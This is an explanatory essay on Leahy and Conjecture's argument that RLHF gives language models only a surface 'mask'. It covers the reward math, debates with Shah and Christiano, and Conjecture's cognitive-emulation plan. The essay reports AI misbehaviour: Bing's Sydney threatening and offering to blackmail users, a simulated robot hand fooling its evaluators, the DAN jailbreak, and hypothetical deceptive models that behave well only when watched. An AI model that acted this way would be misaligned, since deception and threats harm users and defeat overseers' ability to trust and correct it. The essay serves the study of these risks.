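# Connor Leahy and Conjecture on RLHF as surface compliance

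## How RLHF works, and what Leahy and Conjecture argued up to 2022

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and it became a standard part of turning a text predictor into an assistant. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that RLHF puts a friendly mask on a language model without changing what lies underneath. This can be described as surface compliance, meaning good behaviour in the situations that training covered without a matching change in what the model would do in others. A model's disposition is what it tends to do across situations, including those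 outside its training.

Leahy came to the subject by building language models. In 2019, while still a student, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The group set out to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, and by February 2022 it had released a large text dataset, The Pile, and a series of models up to GPT-NeoX-20B. In March 2022 Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leahy ran it until 2026. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* page lists its first research directions as new frames for reasoning about large language models, interpretability (working out how a network computes by studying its internals), and the history and philosophy of alignment. In a 2022 interview Leahy called the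 idea that neural networks are uninterpretable black boxes "completely wrong".

### From base model to assistant

RLHF begins with a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text. A base model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further with RLHF and other methods, gave the name and the dates of the two terms, then stopped.

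Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a narrower goal. In the recipe that OpenAI set out for its InstructGPT models in 2022, it came in three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers show the model roughly 10,000 prompts with good answers and train it to predict those answers. The model picks up the question-and-answer format.
2. **Reward model.** People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, to give the preferred answers higher scores. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 2 points corresponds to about 88%.
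3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

RLHF had a large effect on the output people saw. In OpenAI's own evaluation, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3.

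### The objective and its optimum

The third step maximises this quantity:

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The starting model is the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

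With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula is derived by setting the derivative of the objective with respect to each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1. The logarithm of new over old probability then equals reward / β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives this derivation and also applies the result to training on automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The formula therefore still matters even though RLHF is now, in Lambert's words, "just one piece of post-training".

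For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the harmful one 20% of the time and the safe one 80% of the time, the harmful answer scores 2 points lower, and β is 0.5. Z cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the calculation can use odds. The odds of the harmful answer start at 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(−2 / 0.5) = exp(−4), or about 0.0183, which leaves odds of about 0.0046 and a probability of about 0.46%, or once in 220 tries. With β at 1, the probability would fall only to 3.3%, and with β at 0.2, it would fall to about 0.001%.

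Training here reweights answers the starting model could already give. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so an answer that was possible before stays possible. Korbak and colleagues discuss a different target, a flat ban on swear words, which sets the probability of every text containing them to zero. The starting odds also affect the result. Suppose an unusual prompt makes the starting model give the harmful answer 95% of the time, and the reward gap is still 2 points. The same multiplication leaves the harmful answer at about 26%. If the reward model fails to detect the harm in that unusual context and scores both answers alike, the figure stays at 95%.

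The formula describes the probabilities of outputs, not the computation that produces them, so it doesn't prove that RLHF is superficial. A network could reach 0.46% through a thin filter over an unchanged process or through a thorough change in how it represents harm, and the formula would hold either way. The formula also describes an ideal. Real training uses a limited sample of prompts to adjust one set of weights shared across all prompts. The effect on the remaining prompts depends on how the change generalises, which has to be found by experiment.

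The reward is also a weak point, whatever happens inside the model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. They cite a simulated robotic hand that was meant to learn to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the object and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

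### Conjecture's picture of language models

Conjecture's early writing was mostly about the base model. *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote there in 2022, argues against treating a language model as an agent with goals. The essay compares a base model to a law of physics, which governs a rock and a person alike, regardless of what the person wants. In the same way, a model trained on prediction can generate a villain, the detective chasing him, or an encyclopedia entry. The essay calls the model the simulator and the characters simulacra. A character may plan and persuade, but it disappears when the scene changes, and the model would just as readily produce a character with the opposite aims. janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" is the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives.

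If that is right, the question of what a base model "really wants" has no good answer, and the helpful assistant is one more character, which further training has made much more likely than the others. This view fits the reweighting formula well, but fits less well with the idea of a single hidden creature behind the assistant.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, also by janus, appeared in November 2022. Leahy commented on a draft, according to the acknowledgements in the forum version. The post compares davinci, the GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean to 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same non-committal answer every time, often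 with more than 99% probability on each successive word.

janus also tried to dislodge the pattern. When janus interrupted the answer about bugs with a remark that some people "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model worked the remark in and then ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not restore the base model's variety either. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. The narrowing also appeared in odd material that the training examples had probably never included, such as an internet-forum story about a lawyer hired by an AI. janus took this as a sign that a fairly small amount of further training had changed the model's behavior far beyond the training examples. That is close to the opposite of surface compliance, although nobody had intended the change.

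The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". janus then learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction and an apology at the top. OpenAI's published description shows that the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top rating, 7 out of 7. The post's observations still hold, but they are evidence about this kind of supervised fine-tuning. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied output than their base models.

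RLHF can produce collapse when developers push it too far. The correction cites a model that OpenAI had overtrained on a reward for positive sentiment, which ended up steering every story to a wedding party. Text-davinci-002 may also give uniform answers for a more ordinary reason, because a developer who wants the best answer to a question does not want a sample of all plausible ones. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a good assistant answers "probably" every time, whereas a text predictor might say "yes" four times out of five.

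### Two discussions in December 2022

Leahy's argument from this period is clearest in a written discussion with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Leahy argued that as developers train systems on more kinds of task, training favours skills that carry over to new ones, much as a system that can drive many red cars will manage a blue one. He did not expect values to carry over in the same way. A system may look aligned because it is too weak to take the actions on which its goals and ours differ (his example was hooking all humans up to "super heroin"), then quickly become able to take them. He expected this speed because humans had gone from farming to spaceflight in a very short time, and because a system that can improve its own thinking speeds up further.

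This is usually called the "sharp left turn". Leahy disliked the term because it suggests deception or malice, which he did not consider the interesting part. In his account, behaviour diverges because training never settled what the system would do with its new options, and this requires no hidden intent.

Shah accepted much of this. He agreed that capabilities would generalise and that goals might not, but he didn't think goals would definitely fail to. He also thought that, probably at least a year before a system could take over the world, it would already have to be pursuing goals about as coherently as a person does. That would leave time to watch it closely and penalise bad behaviour, and the easiest way for training to remove that behaviour might be to make the system want to behave well. Leahy replied that this assumed the hard part was already solved, since nobody could yet catch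 every failure even in GPT-3. He put the chance of AI getting out of control and disempowering humanity at 90%, while Shah thought it less likely than not.

The exchange most relevant to RLHF was about a made-up fault, a model that sometimes writes "lilac" where it should write "violet". Shah expected fine-tuning to fix it, because fine-tuning works well in practice. A model trained on summaries, for example, writes summaries. Leahy wanted some assurance about the cases nobody checks. A model that summarises well might still fail on seventeenth-century Bulgarian literature, and the developer would learn of it from a customer. If all we can do is change how a model "appears to behave", he said, we are still very far from robust alignment. Shah rejected that standard for judging present systems and preferred to ask whether developers can correct a model that does something bad when it had the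 knowledge to do something good. Neither persuaded the other. I think they disagreed about how much good behaviour on tested cases should count as evidence about untested ones, rather than about what fine-tuning does to a model.

On 11 December, Alfour and Paul Christiano discussed in more detail how supervision might fail. Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, was lead author on the 2017 paper that set the pattern for modern RLHF. He sketched a scheme in which one network both proposes plans and answers questions that help humans judge them. He saw two main ways this could fail. The judgements might not be good enough, or training might produce a model that scores well only to serve some other aim, which it then pursues outside the training situations.

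Alfour described a case in which supervisors can judge plans up to a day ahead, but the planner learns to look years ahead and proposes a plan whose harm would come too late for the supervisors to foresee. Christiano asked what would improve the planner without also improving the supervisor, given that both learn from the same data in the same network. Alfour then argued instead that a planner that uses outside tools and keeps notes on the internet becomes part of a larger system, whose workings are no longer contained in the network that humans are supervising. Christiano thought this only moved the difficulty elsewhere, since people with writing and calculators are in the same position, and faster AI would speed up the solutions along with the problem.

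They also disagreed about whether researchers would get useful warning. Alfour expected methods that work in the laboratory to break when systems start to act in the world. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study in advance how models exploit flaws in their reward, and gave better than even odds that they could do the same for deceptive models, if those turn out to be a problem at all. He broadly agreed that RLHF does not help with the risk Alfour described. But that risk arises from what a model becomes part of after training, so his agreement does not support the idea that RLHF leaves the model itself unchanged.

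## The 2023 claim that RLHF puts a mask on an alien system

Leahy made the best-known version of his argument two months after these discussions. In early February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Within days, users were posting threats that the chatbot had written to them. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* included Leahy's comments that month.

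Leahy called such systems "alien" and thought it made little sense to ask whether an alien is good or evil. He said they were not becoming less alien as they became more powerful. If anything, he said, "we're putting a nice little mask on them with a smiley face". In his view, the mask stays on if nobody pushes too far, but an unexpected prompt brings out a "massive underbelly of insanity".

In the same article, the reporter paraphrases Leahy as making a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning doesn't change the fundamentally alien nature of the underlying AI. When quoted directly, Leahy compares weaker systems with more powerful ones. He doesn't directly compare a base model with the same model after RLHF, which is needed to support the claim.

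### The rest of the 2023 record

The mask remark comes from this one interview, and the other 2023 sources add less than their titles suggest. In April, Leahy appeared on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The page for the episode, *Connor Leahy on the State of AI and Alignment Research* (2023), lists a twelve-minute chapter on RLHF, from 17:56 to 29:53, but the chapter title doesn't show what he concluded.

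The fullest written version of Leahy's reasoning is his June interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Greenberg raised the common objection that a really intelligent system would surely know what people meant by a request. Leahy answered that the problem is less whether these systems understand what we want than whether they care. He said ChatGPT could explain its creators' intentions rather well and mostly avoided insulting people, but when someone gives it a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safety training, "it's all out the damn window". He wanted to know how to make a system "deeply" do what its users want. He didn't mention RLHF or a mask in this answer, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF.

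The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a weaker source for the 2023 claim. Its long interview with Leahy has a chapter of almost fourteen minutes on AI architecture and RLHF, but MLST says it was recorded in December 2022. The podcast's chapter list for his debate with the programmer George Hotz covers power, sovereignty and limits on computing, but has no entry for RLHF.

### The shoggoth drawing

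Leahy did not invent the image, which O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, traces to a drawing that Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted on 30 December 2022. It showed a monster labelled "GPT-3" and the same monster wearing a small smiley-face mask, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". Both were shoggoths, shapeless, eye-covered creatures from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. In the story, they rebel against the makers who bred them as servants.

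@TetraspaceWest told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way humans don't understand. The comparison did not have to mean that a language model was evil or sentient. Leahy similarly refused to call an alien good or evil. He described a smiley-face mask some weeks after the drawing began to spread, so he was probably borrowing from it.

In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert reproduces a more detailed version of the picture, which the artist anthrupad posted on 5 February 2023. The creature represents the product of pretraining, a small human face represents supervised fine-tuning, and a smiley on a stick represents RLHF. By then the blogger Scott Alexander had used the drawing to explain janus's *Simulators*. In Alexander's account, punishing a simulator for playing bad characters makes it play good ones, until it plays only the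 helpful assistant.

That differs from the theory the drawing suggests, because a simulator has no character of its own to hide. In March a LessWrong user, Robert_AIZI, asked whether there was any evidence of a "real identity" in a language model, or whether it might be "a pile of masks". Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must be doing the acting. That is hard to dispute, but a network that computes every character need not have wishes that none of the characters share.

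Roose wrote that most AI researchers that spring agreed that models trained with RLHF behaved better than models without it, but that some of them thought the underlying model was as weird and inscrutable as before. Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023) reprinted part of his article. Much of the argument about the mask comes from treating these two compatible opinions as contradictory.

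### Three claims in one image

The mask combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

**The system stays alien.** After RLHF, the network still reaches its answers by processes unlike human thought. This is the claim that Leahy's words support most directly. If it is true, a researcher who compared the network before and after training would find mostly the same internal mechanisms, and the network would still make mistakes that no human would make. The claim implies very little about danger. A chess program chooses moves by methods that no person uses, but its owner can rely on it to play legal chess.

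The surface compliance claim is that training suppresses bad behaviour only in situations like those it covered. Leahy's remarks about unexpected prompts and jailbreaks support it well, although he never said how unusual a prompt has to be. Suppose a base model gives harmful answers to 40% of a set of risky requests, and RLHF cuts this to 1% when the requests are worded in the ordinary way. Testers then put the same requests into a form that the training never included, and the base model's rate is still 40%. If training worked only on the familiar form, the RLHF model's rate should also be near 40%. If it stays at 1%, the claim is wrong for this kind of change. At 10%, training has cut the rate by 30 points instead of 39, so about three quarters of its effect has carried over.

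A tester who finds 10% harmful answers needs the base model's figure to tell whether old behaviour has come back. If the base model had given harmful answers to only 5% of the reworded requests, the further training would have increased the rate of harmful answers, and there would have been no hidden behaviour for a mask to cover.

**The model learns to conceal.** On this claim, the model keeps some aim that its developers would object to and behaves well because it expects them to check. It should then misbehave when it sees a sign that nobody is watching, even if the request is familiar, and give a good answer to a strange request that looks like a test. Penalising the failures that developers notice could also make the rest harder to find, because it would reward better hiding.

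Leahy's 2023 statements give this third claim little support. In his image, developers put the mask on the system and it comes off when a user pushes, whereas a competent deceiver would keep it on. He also told Greenberg that GPT-4 gives a plausible story when asked why it did something, but may give a completely different one if you delete the first and ask again. He said this happens because GPT-4 has no access to its own reasoning and doesn't know why it makes its decisions. Such a system gives false accounts of itself without trying to hide anything. Leahy was interested in deception, and the December 2022 recording has a two-minute chapter on it, but his mask remark doesn't depend on it.

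### Why he thought so

One reason for the claim comes from how RLHF works, though Leahy mostly left it implicit in 2023. The reward model scores only the answer, so a network that now treats harm as something to avoid gets the same reward for the same answer as one that has only learned which phrases to leave out. This is cruder than TIME's description of RLHF as an attempt to reduce the "thought processes" that lead to bad outcomes.

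Whether training produces a shallow or a deep change depends on which solution is easier for the algorithm to find, and Shah had suggested in December that it might be the deep one. The mask claim depends on the shallow solution being easier to find, but Leahy didn't argue for this in his 2023 statements.

Leahy's second reason was that nobody can look inside the system and check. He told Greenberg that a neural network is "billions and billions" of numbers, and that he couldn't explain why GPT had given a particular answer or go in and patch it. He said that we have no idea how these systems work, then changed this to "basically no idea" when Greenberg suggested he might be exaggerating a bit. A year earlier he had called the view of neural networks as uninterpretable black boxes "completely wrong". The two statements can be reconciled because he still thought the problem was solvable. He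 said that if the greatest physicists worked on it instead of string theory, they might solve it in ten years or so.

However, this second reason does not support the first claim, that the system stays alien beneath the mask after training. If the internals can't be seen, nobody can tell whether RLHF has changed them. Not knowing the internals is still a good reason to distrust a clean test result, and Leahy used it that way when he asked how he was supposed to know what the system would do until he tried it.

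Leahy's best evidence was the jailbreaks. The most famous was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that could get ChatGPT to produce violent or sexually explicit text against OpenAI's rules. Leahy cited Alexander's observation that OpenAI's excellent engineers had tried very hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, and that Twitter users had got around their efforts in two hours. Leahy thought the engineers had failed because nobody knew how to prevent such outputs, not because they were negligent.

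DAN shows that OpenAI's training had not covered the situations that users later invented. It is less clear that it shows the return of an older self, because the prompt tells ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions, and fine-tuning makes a model better at playing characters on request. The jailbreak may set the trained habit of following instructions against the trained habit of refusing harmful ones. Branwen said something related in the March discussion, that jailbreaks often work by swapping one persona for another. On that reading, training has not determined which persona should prevail, and the jailbreak can be explained without assuming an alien system beneath both.

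### Bing's chatbot

The Bing episode was much more vivid than DAN. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential rules. When he later asked what it knew about him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and expose him, then deleted the messages. It also repeatedly declared its love to Roose. Farrell and Shalizi recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that one of Roose's friends in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". Leahy called Sydney "a warning shot".

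Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because the chatbot may not have been through RLHF at all. Within days, Branwen guessed that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF work that went into ChatGPT, then hurried it out to beat Google. Simon Willison repeated the idea on 19 February in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and said that it matched some of his own suspicions.

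Several things made the guess plausible. The new Bing launched only about ten weeks after ChatGPT, which is little time to collect human comparisons and build a reward model. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the project, publicly described its preparation as involving fine-tuning, simulated conversations with hostile users and automatic labelling of the results, but she didn't mention reinforcement learning. Microsoft also admitted that the chatbot tended to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. A model that has only learned to imitate dialogue could well do this, since each hostile turn makes another more likely.

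In March Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. According to one press report later that year, OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre answers. Another described RLHF on Microsoft's version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers, but didn't make clear whether this happened before the launch or after the trouble started. Most likely, the February chatbot had had little or no RLHF, but the public record doesn't settle the question.

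On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found them similar to those Roose and others received in February. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature built on earlier models, and that it had been testing the feature in India since late 2020. If the complaint is genuine, users encountered a hostile Sydney before Microsoft had ChatGPT to imitate, which also fits the idea that the trouble came from Microsoft's own preparation.

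If Branwen was right, the model users talked to in February had no RLHF and at most had supervised fine-tuning, the human face in anthrupad's drawing, so its behaviour did not show an RLHF mask slipping. janus had made the same kind of mistake three months earlier, blaming RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002. Comparing Bing with ChatGPT might even count in RLHF's favour, because users found it much harder to get threats out of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough, though, because the two chatbots had different underlying models and hidden instructions, and only Bing's chatbot could search the web.

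Leahy's wider point, that developers could not reliably control what these systems did, still holds. He told TIME that "we cannot bound what these systems do at all", and that nobody had intended ChatGPT's response to DAN or Bing's behaviour. Whatever method it used, Microsoft had plainly tried to produce a polite assistant and had failed in public. That failure is evidence about the state of the engineering in early 2023, but it can't show what RLHF does to a model.

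### Replies at the time

The people who debated Leahy in 2023 mostly challenged him on points other than his claim about RLHF. Greenberg pressed him on how an AI would go from doing bad things to taking over the world. Hotz, according to the debate's notes, believed that truly aligned AI is impossible and wanted to spread AI widely so that no single system could dominate. That position gave him no reason to defend RLHF. Leahy was more optimistic than Hotz, since he held that alignment is a technical problem with a solution.

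Paul Christiano published the best defence of RLHF, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, in January 2023, shortly before Leahy's mask remark, so it was not a reply to him. In it he explained why he had worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had never thought RLHF sufficient, because human judgements might not be good enough and a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond. He had given Alfour similar reasons in December. He hoped to address these problems with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and then train on them. All of these methods depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to had thought even that was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked.

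He also answered an objection similar to the mask claim, that RLHF "covers up problems" and so keeps people from fixing them properly. He agreed that RLHF can produce a model whose behavior all looks fine even though some of it is bad. But he replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. They can also train a model under a deliberately weak judge and have a stronger judge check its answers, which produces realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer. And he argued that if nobody used RLHF, developers would try "a thousand other hacks" before turning to deeper solutions.

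This is a good answer to the charge that RLHF holds back research, but it leaves open how a particular trained model will behave on a prompt that nobody tried. Christiano conceded a good deal on that question. The research he most wanted included work on robustness when developers cannot train on the situations a model will meet in use. He also wanted work on cases where a model "knows" what people want and does something else, which is Leahy's distinction between understanding and caring. He was less sure about concealment, and called it "a completely open empirical question" whether deceptive models would emerge despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made this plausible but couldn't raise anyone's estimate of its probability from 50% to 90%.

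One commenter objected to Christiano that RLHF deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success, since it was almost the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3. Christiano thought instead that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational product anyone could try. If he was right, the lack of RLHF does not explain how Bing behaved as Sydney, and the episode is fair evidence about fine-tuning in general. But if the lack of RLHF does explain that behavior, then RLHF does more in long, hostile conversations than a thin mask would.

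Christiano and Leahy could agree that RLHF had not made any model safe and still disagree about what to do next. Christiano saw failures as things to find, train on and learn from. Leahy doubted that this would ever assure a developer about untested cases. Adversarial training is one way to test the disagreement. If training on known jailbreaks makes new kinds steadily harder to find, good behaviour is spreading beyond the examples. If people keep finding new kinds as easily as before, each round of training has only covered the prompts it included.

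## Cognitive emulation and the case against the labs' safety plans, 2023 to 2026

Conjecture planned to get around the problem of untested cases by building bounded systems, whose abilities their makers could predict and limit in advance. The company announced the plan on 25 February 2023, eight days after TIME ran Leahy's remark about the mask. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Conjecture thought a bounded system was a far simpler target than an AGI with the right values, and a useful step towards one.

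### The five parts

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, is named for the first part of the plan, which is to emulate the logic of human thought. Conjecture's example was a program that plays chess well for the same reasons people do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, finds very strong moves, but a grandmaster can often only guess at the reasons for them. A chess CoEm would go through steps a player could follow, such as noticing an exposed king, considering a few attacks and checking the replies.

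Conjecture wanted cognitive emulation to produce a system that people could trust because they understood it, which did not require copying a brain. A neural network or ordinary code could carry out any given step, as long as the step did what the human reasoning would do and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. People who propose scanning a brain and simulating its neurons would instead trust the copy because they trust the copying process, even though the copy itself would remain a black box.

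The second part is to minimise Magic, Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone understanding how. Conjecture counted most of modern machine learning as Magic, along with much of human intuition. The company accepted that a useful system would need some Magic but wanted to keep track of where it was and why. Its model was the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code that escapes the usual memory checks as "unsafe", so that anyone hunting for a memory fault knows where to look first.

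Conjecture also wanted to predict, track and bound what a system can do. Developers can forecast fairly well how a language model's prediction error will fall as they add computing power, but the forecast doesn't tell them which abilities will appear. Users were still discovering new abilities and failures in GPT-3 long after its release. Conjecture hoped that developers who understood each part of a system would notice when it was about to move from harmless abilities to dangerous ones.

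Conjecture chose the human range as the limit because laws, contracts and workplaces already assume human limits, and because we have long experience of how people fail. It noted in a footnote that it didn't think people were especially safe. From this reasoning it drew a test, which was that you should be able to replace the humans in any scheme with CoEms without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Suppose one clerk in a firm prepares payments and another approves them. If a CoEm takes over the first job, the second clerk should still catch the usual mistakes. A system that prepared a million payments an hour would fail the test even if it handled each one just as a person would, because the second clerk couldn't keep up.

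The last part is that people should be able to redirect the system to new tasks and correct it. Humans are like this up to a point. Speedrunners work extremely hard to lower an arbitrary number, and most workers will do many kinds of task for pay. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like thinking, and thought it could leave out most emotions, values and desires.

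Conjecture acknowledged that CoEm would not protect against a malicious or careless user. It hoped that careful users would use such systems to work on alignment, including methods that would apply to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), before anyone deployed the first AGI.

### How far this is an answer to RLHF

Conjecture never mentions RLHF in the proposal. A footnote defines the approach it rejects as "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL + other junk", which covers RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and the base model. This objection is much broader than the mask claim. If RLHF were shown to change a model's disposition thoroughly, the mask claim would be wrong, but Conjecture's objection would stand, because nobody would understand the new disposition any better than the old one. The mask claim could also be right even if CoEm were impossible to build.

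Leahy's interviews from that year connect the two. He had complained to TIME and Greenberg that nobody could bound, explain or patch these models, and CoEm was a plan for systems without those faults. However, a base model that has had no RLHF has the same faults, so these remarks explain why he wanted CoEm but add no evidence about what RLHF does.

### Objections to the proposal

Most readers who replied to the proposal online wanted to know what Conjecture planned to do. The company had said it would share few technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Several asked for a single concrete experiment or research path. One wrote that the text "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". Another couldn't see why anyone would keep a method for controlling powerful AI secret. One possible reason is that instructions for building a human-level system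 would also help people who wanted to remove its limits, but secrecy left outsiders with nothing to check.

A commenter who put his own chess rating at about 1400 challenged the chess example. He said that he looked only a few moves ahead and relied mostly on an opaque sense of which positions were good, which he had built up by playing many games and couldn't put into words or pass on. AlphaZero, which also combines learned judgement with search, had struck him as the first program that played the way he did. If he is right, a system that is good at chess for human reasons would contain a good deal of Magic. Conjecture had partly conceded this by counting human intuition as Magic, but it didn't explain how to get the skill without the intuition.

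Three other readers, who spent a few hours on the proposal together, questioned whether understanding a system lets you predict it. They pointed out that even with a complete account of a two-year-old's brain, you could not predict what the same person could do at thirty. A CoEm that learns would raise the same problem. Conjecture could perhaps limit what it learns, but then the safety would come more from that restriction than from the CoEm's human way of thinking.

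The speed and number of CoEms cause a similar difficulty. A critic argued that one CoEm working at human speed is of little use for solving alignment, since one could hire a person instead. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would do the work of a million people, and nobody has experience supervising that. Conjecture's swap test rules out such a system, but the stated purpose of CoEms was to speed up research greatly. The more they did so, the less human experience would apply to them.

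Another reader disputed the premise that we know how to make human-level systems safe, noting that the companies racing towards AGI are made up of humans and that Conjecture was withholding its methods because of them.

Several commenters thought the project resembled AI from before deep learning, when researchers tried to assemble intelligence out of parts they understood. That had worked poorly until the field, as one of them put it, switched to Magic. Conjecture itself had compared AlphaZero with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, to illustrate why its own path to AGI would be slower. AlphaZero is stronger and in some sense simpler, while Deep Blue needed a great deal of work by hand. By 2023, developers could use a language model for the steps that nobody knew how to write down. This makes the approach more practical than it was in Deep Blue's time, but it also reintroduces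 Magic, because developers don't fully understand how the model carries out those steps.

A slow method of building AI helps only if developers using faster methods wait. One sympathetic commenter guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, while mainstream AI would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. He estimated that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and thought Conjecture had a few million. He liked the idea but wanted a plan for buying time, which the proposal didn't contain.

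### The June 2023 critique and the argument about the race

In June 2023 two anonymous critics from the AI safety community published a long assessment of Conjecture. They judged most of its research to be poor, and said that it had grown to at least 22 people on about $10 million before it had promising results. They were sceptical that CoEm was feasible and noted that the company had not answered requests for detail. Many of its interpretability researchers had left after the change of direction, even though the company wanted to understand its systems. Leahy had become less enthusiastic about interpretability research, and in a talk at MIT that March he argued that it would by default probably do more harm than good. Part of the critique concerned his trustworthiness and relied on confidential sources, so readers could not check it.

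Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece". It agreed that its research output had been weak, and said it had already written as much, but objected that the critics had not engaged with its current direction. The critics replied that there was little public information to engage with. They had the stronger argument on this point, because although Conjecture was entitled to keep its method secret, it could hardly expect outsiders to give it credit for a method they had not seen.

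The two sides also disagreed about who was driving the race. The critics held Leahy partly responsible, because EleutherAI had released large models openly and the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI had recruited much of his first team from it. Conjecture replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were driving the race, and that they were building superintelligence by choice rather than because investors demanded it. It thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, and that the Alignment Research Center had helped to make the model look safe by testing it. Leahy had signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems, and Conjecture said that none of the three companies' leaders had. It argued that any reasonable organisation would stop if it had no solution to alignment.

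The critics agreed with some of this. They called OpenAI extremely harmful and said that Anthropic had added to the race but had also done substantial safety research. They didn't think any of it answered their concerns about Conjecture.

### The case against the labs' methods

Leahy's criticism of the companies became more systematic in 2024, when he, Alfour and colleagues published *The Compendium*, a long online document meant to collect their arguments about the race to AGI and how to avoid catastrophe. He discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, along with the companies' motives and the need for a science of intelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, criticizes those motives more bluntly in *The Race to AGI*, arguing that the leading companies are run largely by utopians who fear that the wrong people will build AGI first, and who therefore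 cut corners on safety and weaken regulation.

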